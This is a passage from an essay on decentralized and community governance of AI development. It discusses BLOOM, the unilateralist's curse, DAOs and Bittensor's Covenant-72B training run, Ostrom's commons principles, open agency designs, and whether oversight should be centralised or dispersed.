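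This was fairly good oversight before release. Participants could examine the training data and object to it while there was still time to change it, and outsiders could read much of the documentation. *Is Decentralized AI Safer?* (Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan, 2022) describes a similar case, in which EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, held long public discussions about safety and ethics while it built an open model similar to OpenAI's GPT-3.

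After release, BigScience could not see what people did with their copies of the model or recall them. To enforce the licence, somebody would have to discover a violation, identify the user and pay for a lawsuit. Even without enforcement, a hospital with a legal department would probably obey the ban on medical advice, but the licence probably wouldn't deter a fraudster.

Members who lose an argument in an open-source project can copy the work and start their own version. This gives the leaders of ordinary software projects a reason to behave well, because they lose contributors if they don't. But if the argument is about whether a model is too dangerous to publish, the least cautious members can decide for everybody by publishing their own copy.

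### One careless group out of ten

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse. When several well-meaning groups can each act alone, the group that most underestimates the danger is the one that acts.

Suppose ten independent groups could each release the same dangerous model, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. The chance that all ten decide correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 40%. To bring that down to 5%, each group would have to cut its error rate to about 0.5%.

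Now suppose the groups hand the decision to five reviewers, and at least three must approve. Each reviewer is much less reliable than the groups were, and wrongly approves a dangerous model 20% of the time. The chance that three, four or five of them make this mistake is:

**10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058, or about 6%**

The reviewers' errors have to be independent, though. If there is a 10% chance that a misleading test report fools all five, and each reviewer is still wrong 20% of the time overall, the chance of a bad release rises to about 11%. If all five always make the same mistakes, the chance is 20%, the same as with one reviewer. Reviewers should therefore run different tests and write down their conclusions before they talk to each other.

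Requiring all five reviewers to approve would cut the risk to 0.03%. But if each one also wrongly rejects safe models 20% of the time, only a third of safe models would get through.

A vote also can't prevent a release if a reviewer who loses it can publish the weights anyway. The group could encrypt the weights and split the key so that unlocking them takes any three reviewers. Even then, the people who trained the model must have had an unencrypted copy at some point.

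A larger electorate would bring in more points of view, but Clifton and colleagues warn that every voter who sees sensitive information could leak it. If 1,000 voters each have a 0.1% chance of leaking a dangerous technique, the chance that at least one does is 63%, compared with 0.5% for five reviewers. The public can help decide how much risk is acceptable, but only a few people should see the details of a dangerous capability.

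### Which training decisions suit a vote

Allen and colleagues sort the decisions in AI development by how well they suit community control. Votes work best on questions about what people value, and worst on those that need technical skill. The table follows their reasoning, and its last two rows extend it to decisions they don't discuss.

| Decision | Does it suit a community vote? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
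| How the model should behave on contested questions | Yes | The answer depends on people's values |
| Data for the final stages of training | Often | The choice affects bias and behaviour, and people can review samples |
| Data for pre-training | Only general rules, such as a ban on private medical records | There is far too much text for voters to review |
| The network's architecture | No | It is an engineering question |
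| Which dangers to test for, and how much risk to accept before release | Partly, with expert advice | The question mixes values with technical judgement |
| Whether a particular model's results meet the standard | No | Reviewers need expertise and confidential evidence |
| Whether to stop a training run after an alarm | No | Someone has to act within minutes |

A community could still decide in advance who has the power to stop a run, and demand an explanation afterwards.

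### Networks that run on tokens and software

Blockchain enthusiasts hope to enforce a community's decisions automatically. In a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, members vote through a blockchain program that can then carry out the result, for example by paying a developer.

Clifton and colleagues argue for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) using the example of a 2018 petition in which 4,000 Google employees objected to military uses of the company's technology. Google gave up one contract, but its managers could reverse that decision at any time. In a DAO, the employees could have held binding votes. The point about authority is fair, but a blockchain can enforce only what it controls, so it could automatically withhold a payment but not delete a model from someone's computer.

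DAOs have also struggled to vote fairly. They usually give members one vote per token, so the members with the most tokens have the most power, and members can sell their votes. Turnout is often low, and if the holders of 10% of the tokens vote, someone with just over 5% can decide the result alone.

Some DAOs use quadratic voting, which makes a member's votes proportional to the square root of their tokens. Someone with 10,000 tokens gets 100 votes instead of 10,000. But if that person opens 100 accounts and puts 100 tokens in each, every account gets 10 votes, for a total of 1,000. The DAO could prevent this by checking identities, but many blockchain users value their anonymity. According to Allen and colleagues, many DAOs also have a security council that can overturn votes in case of fraud, which brings back the trusted authority that the blockchain was supposed to replace.

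DAOs also do not automatically attract a broad public. Clifton and colleagues cite an informal survey of 422 participants, 79% of whom were men between 20 and 40.

### Covenant-72B and Bittensor

Bittensor, a blockchain network still active in the second half of 2026, shows what software can and can't check. People who contribute to its AI projects are paid in its token, TAO, and each project runs on its own "subnet". On one subnet, the company Covenant AI organised the training of a 72-billion-parameter language model over the ordinary internet.

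As Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Covenant-72B*, anyone with suitable hardware could join without permission, and at least 70 participants did. Each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are expensive data-centre hardware. Training proceeded in rounds:

1. Every participant started with the same copy of the model and trained it for 20 minutes on assigned data.
2. Each uploaded a heavily compressed summary of the changes.
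3. A program called a validator tried out a sample of the changes and measured whether they made the model better at predicting text.
4. The validator chose up to 20 contributions, and every participant added their average to the model.

The validator also checked for cheating. It gave a participant a negative score if the participant's changes helped more with random data than with the data it was supposed to have used, because the participant had probably copied someone else's work. The software also scaled the contributions so that no single one could dominate the average. Each round had a mean of 24.4 active participants, and the validator accepted 16.9 of them.

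The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. That was a good result for a model trained by strangers over the internet, but LLaMA-2 came out in 2023.

Covenant-72B also used far less compute than the thresholds in frontier AI regulation. The formula for training compute gives 6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU's threshold and less than 1% of California's. BLOOM used slightly less. The size and length of the rounds imply that the main run would have taken about 80 days without interruptions. At that pace, the network would need nearly five years to reach the EU's threshold and more than 40 to reach California's. More participants could shorten this a lot, but in 2026 distributed training was not a serious way for communities to build frontier models or a good way for a developer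 to evade the rules on such models.

The validator checked whether participants did useful work, not whether the model was safe, so it would not have flagged a model that was getting better at writing malicious code. A network could add safety tests to the scores, but someone would have to choose the tests and decide what to do if the model failed them.

On Bittensor, three keyholders would have the final say over any such change to the network itself. Allen and colleagues list Bittensor among the networks that use token-weighted voting, but according to *Governance*, a page of Bittensor's documentation from mid-2026, there was no voting on the blockchain. For now, the three keys all belong to one foundation and control upgrades directly. A planned system would require approval from two of the three keyholders.

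Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, which its developers updated in August 2026, would give the three keyholders seven days to approve a proposal. Up to 32 representatives of large investors and subnet owners would then have one to two days to cancel it. Cancelling it would take 51% of them, and otherwise it would go ahead automatically. Low turnout would strengthen the three keyholders. If all 32 seats had different holders and half of them missed the deadline, the other 16 could not cancel the proposal, because they would need 17 votes.

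Covenant AI left the Bittensor network in April 2026, a month after publishing its model. Its founder, Sam Dare, called the network "decentralization theatre" and accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the keyholders and punishing the company (The Block, *'It is decentralization theatre'*, 2026). The price of TAO, Bittensor's token, fell about 15% within two hours.

Steeves denied most of this. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) quotes him as saying that he couldn't suspend the company's rewards and had only sold some tokens, as any holder could. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts. He did not respond to the claim that he controlled the keyholders. Bittensor's documentation confirms that power was concentrated, but not that Steeves held it.

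In July, Bittensor changed its rules so that the owner of a project, called a subnet, could lose control of it. *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026) explains that people can now lock up a subnet's tokens to build "conviction", a score that grows with time. Once a subnet is a year old and total conviction exceeds 10% of its tokens, whoever has the highest score becomes the owner. If one investor's score equals 6% of the tokens and another's equals 5%, the first takes over, even if the holders of the other 89% object. This makes it harder for a founder to walk away with a project, but the process is more like a corporate takeover than a democratic vote.

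### Elinor Ostrom's conditions

Communities can govern themselves well without a state or a blockchain. Elinor Ostrom, an American political economist, studied people who shared fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems. She found that some communities had sustained these resources for centuries, although many economists expected each user to take too much until the resource was ruined. Other communities had failed, and Ostrom identified conditions that the lasting ones had in common.

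Three of them matter most for AI. First, everyone knew who had the right to use the resource. Second, users, or people who answered to them, watched for violations. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, the official who enforced the limit on grazing cows could keep half of the fines, which gave him a good reason to look for violations. Third, penalties began small and grew with the seriousness and number of offences, so one mistake didn't alienate a neighbour.

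| Condition | Public assembly for Anthropic | BLOOM | Bittensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear membership | Clear for the sample, but Anthropic's users and others affected had no vote | Clear for the builders, but anyone could use the model | Clear for accounts, but one person can have many |
| Monitoring | None by participants | Good during training, very poor after release | Good for contributions to training, absent for safety |
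| Graduated penalties | None | Complaints or a lawsuit | Low scores and lost rewards for poor work, nothing for a dangerous model |

None of the three is an adequate way to oversee dangerous models. Bittensor comes closest on monitoring and penalties, but only for work its software can measure.

In the communities Ostrom studied, the people who governed a shared resource also used it and bore the consequences. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, an essay that applies Ostrom's work to AI, treats this as the most important feature of those communities. Frontier AI lacks this advantage, because a developer that releases a dangerous model may do most of the damage to strangers, whereas a villager who overgrazes the pasture will struggle to feed their own cows the next year.

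Graduated penalties also work only when offences are small and repeated. They would suit a developer that files reports late or skips minor tests, because a warning followed by rising fines gives it time to improve. They are no use after an irreversible catastrophe.

### The open agency proposal

Supporters of "open agency" designs want to limit dangerous AI without the monopoly that strict approval rules could create. They would build AI from many limited services instead of one model that can do everything. One version of the design sets out who would control the services.

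In this version, each specialised service would cover one field, such as virology, rocketry or macroeconomics. A regulator would approve every service, and developers would erase dangerous knowledge or restrict it to users with security clearance. Antitrust authorities would make sure separate companies or non-profits ran the services. Simpler "glue" models would take a user's request, call on the right services and combine the answers. Anyone could build a glue model, even an open-source one, as long as it had no deep specialist knowledge of its own.

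A regulator would have to verify that last condition, perhaps by requiring developers to train glue models on approved datasets and prove that they had. A zero-knowledge proof could show this without revealing the developer's secrets. The developer would publish short cryptographic fingerprints of the dataset, the training program and the finished weights, then produce a proof that running this program on this data gives exactly these weights. If it had secretly added virology papers, the data would no longer match the fingerprint and the proof would fail.

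Such proofs take far more computing power than the calculation itself. Another method uses less computing power by letting others repeat the work and dispute the result. Both sides record a fingerprint of the model after every step. If their final fingerprints differ, they compare those from the halfway point to find which half contains the first difference, then split that half, and so on. They could find one bad step among a trillion in about 40 comparisons, and a referee would need to rerun only that step. But different chips round numbers slightly differently, so two honest runs may not match. Allen and colleagues conclude that methods for verifying training lag far behind what the most advanced models would require.

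Even a perfect proof would show only how a developer trained one model, not that the model was harmless or that the developer had no second, secret model. The proposal's author therefore concedes that the scheme would need intrusive surveillance of computing hardware. New chips might have to check that a model's weights belonged to an approved model before running it.

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, objects to this kind of surveillance. He points out that the chips used to train AI are the same as those used to play computer games, and that people could pool them over the internet, so governments would have to monitor personal computers to enforce limits on training. Howard considers that unacceptable. He also expects licensing to concentrate power in a few companies and in the board that grants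 the licences.

Covenant-72B partly supports this, because strangers trained a large model together. But they used data-centre chips, not gaming computers, and the result was years behind the frontier. Monitoring large data centres would therefore catch most of the dangerous training for now, with much less intrusion on privacy. Howard also argues that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. The attack on Hugging Face makes that argument less convincing.

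The open agency design has a technical weakness too. The best models today are useful largely because they combine knowledge from many fields. A glue model without specialist knowledge might send the virology service the wrong queries or fail to detect errors in its answers. A glue model capable enough to avoid both problems might also be able to assemble a dangerous plan from answers that each looked harmless.

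### One authority or many

The strongest recent argument for spreading copies of a model across many computers comes from the US government's export-control order in June. *Is Decentralized AI About to Have a Moment?* (Jones, 2026), an article for a cryptocurrency news site, notes that the order took Anthropic's two newest models offline in a single evening. No official could have done that to a model with copies on thousands of computers. But officials couldn't shut down a dangerous model distributed this way either, so dispersal is an advantage only for people who worry more about bad government orders than about dangerous models.

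Countries have faced a similar choice between one authority and many when setting up international institutions. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws lessons from trade and environmental agreements. A central body such as the World Trade Organization can make rules that countries take seriously, while separate bodies can work against each other. For example, the treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged replacement chemicals that turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, and countries took decades to correct this.

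However, central bodies are slow to set up. Nineteen countries needed eight months to agree on a round of tariff cuts in 1947. The round that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months. An AI institution that took that long to negotiate would start work with an obsolete mandate.

Dispersing oversight protects against capture less clearly than its supporters suggest. A company can easily tell whom to lobby when there is a single regulator, but Cihon and colleagues note that powerful organisations can also send representatives to every meeting of every body, which smaller ones lack the resources to do. In a community assembly, the people with time to attend may be activists and professionals who don't represent anyone else. Cihon and colleagues think a badly designed central institution could be worse than having many, so they favour watching whether the existing bodies start to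 coordinate by themselves.

Cosmos Institute would divide oversight according to who knows most about each use of AI. Oncologists who use an AI system learn how it fails in cancer care, so their professional bodies should help set the rules there. Without a new law, a medical board could refuse to certify a clinic that used an unsafe tool, and an insurer could charge the clinic more. One reader replied that professionals may have other motives. For example, a taxi drivers' association might declare self-driving cars unsafe to save its members' jobs. That is a reason to require evidence from such bodies, but most will still know things that a national regulator doesn't.

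The essay leaves security for frontier models and thresholds for dangerous capabilities to governments. It compares this arrangement to irrigation in Valencia, in eastern Spain, where farmers' associations share out the water in each canal and a tribunal that has met for at least five centuries settles disputes. Local groups handle most matters themselves but can turn to a higher authority when they disagree.

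The comparison fails on access, because Valencian farmers can look at the water in their canal. A community can inspect an unreleased frontier model only if its developer agrees or the law requires the developer to allow it. A public assembly could, for example, set the level of risk it would accept from a new model and choose a few technical reviewers to check whether the developer had kept within it. Those reviewers would need the same legal access to the company as a government inspector.
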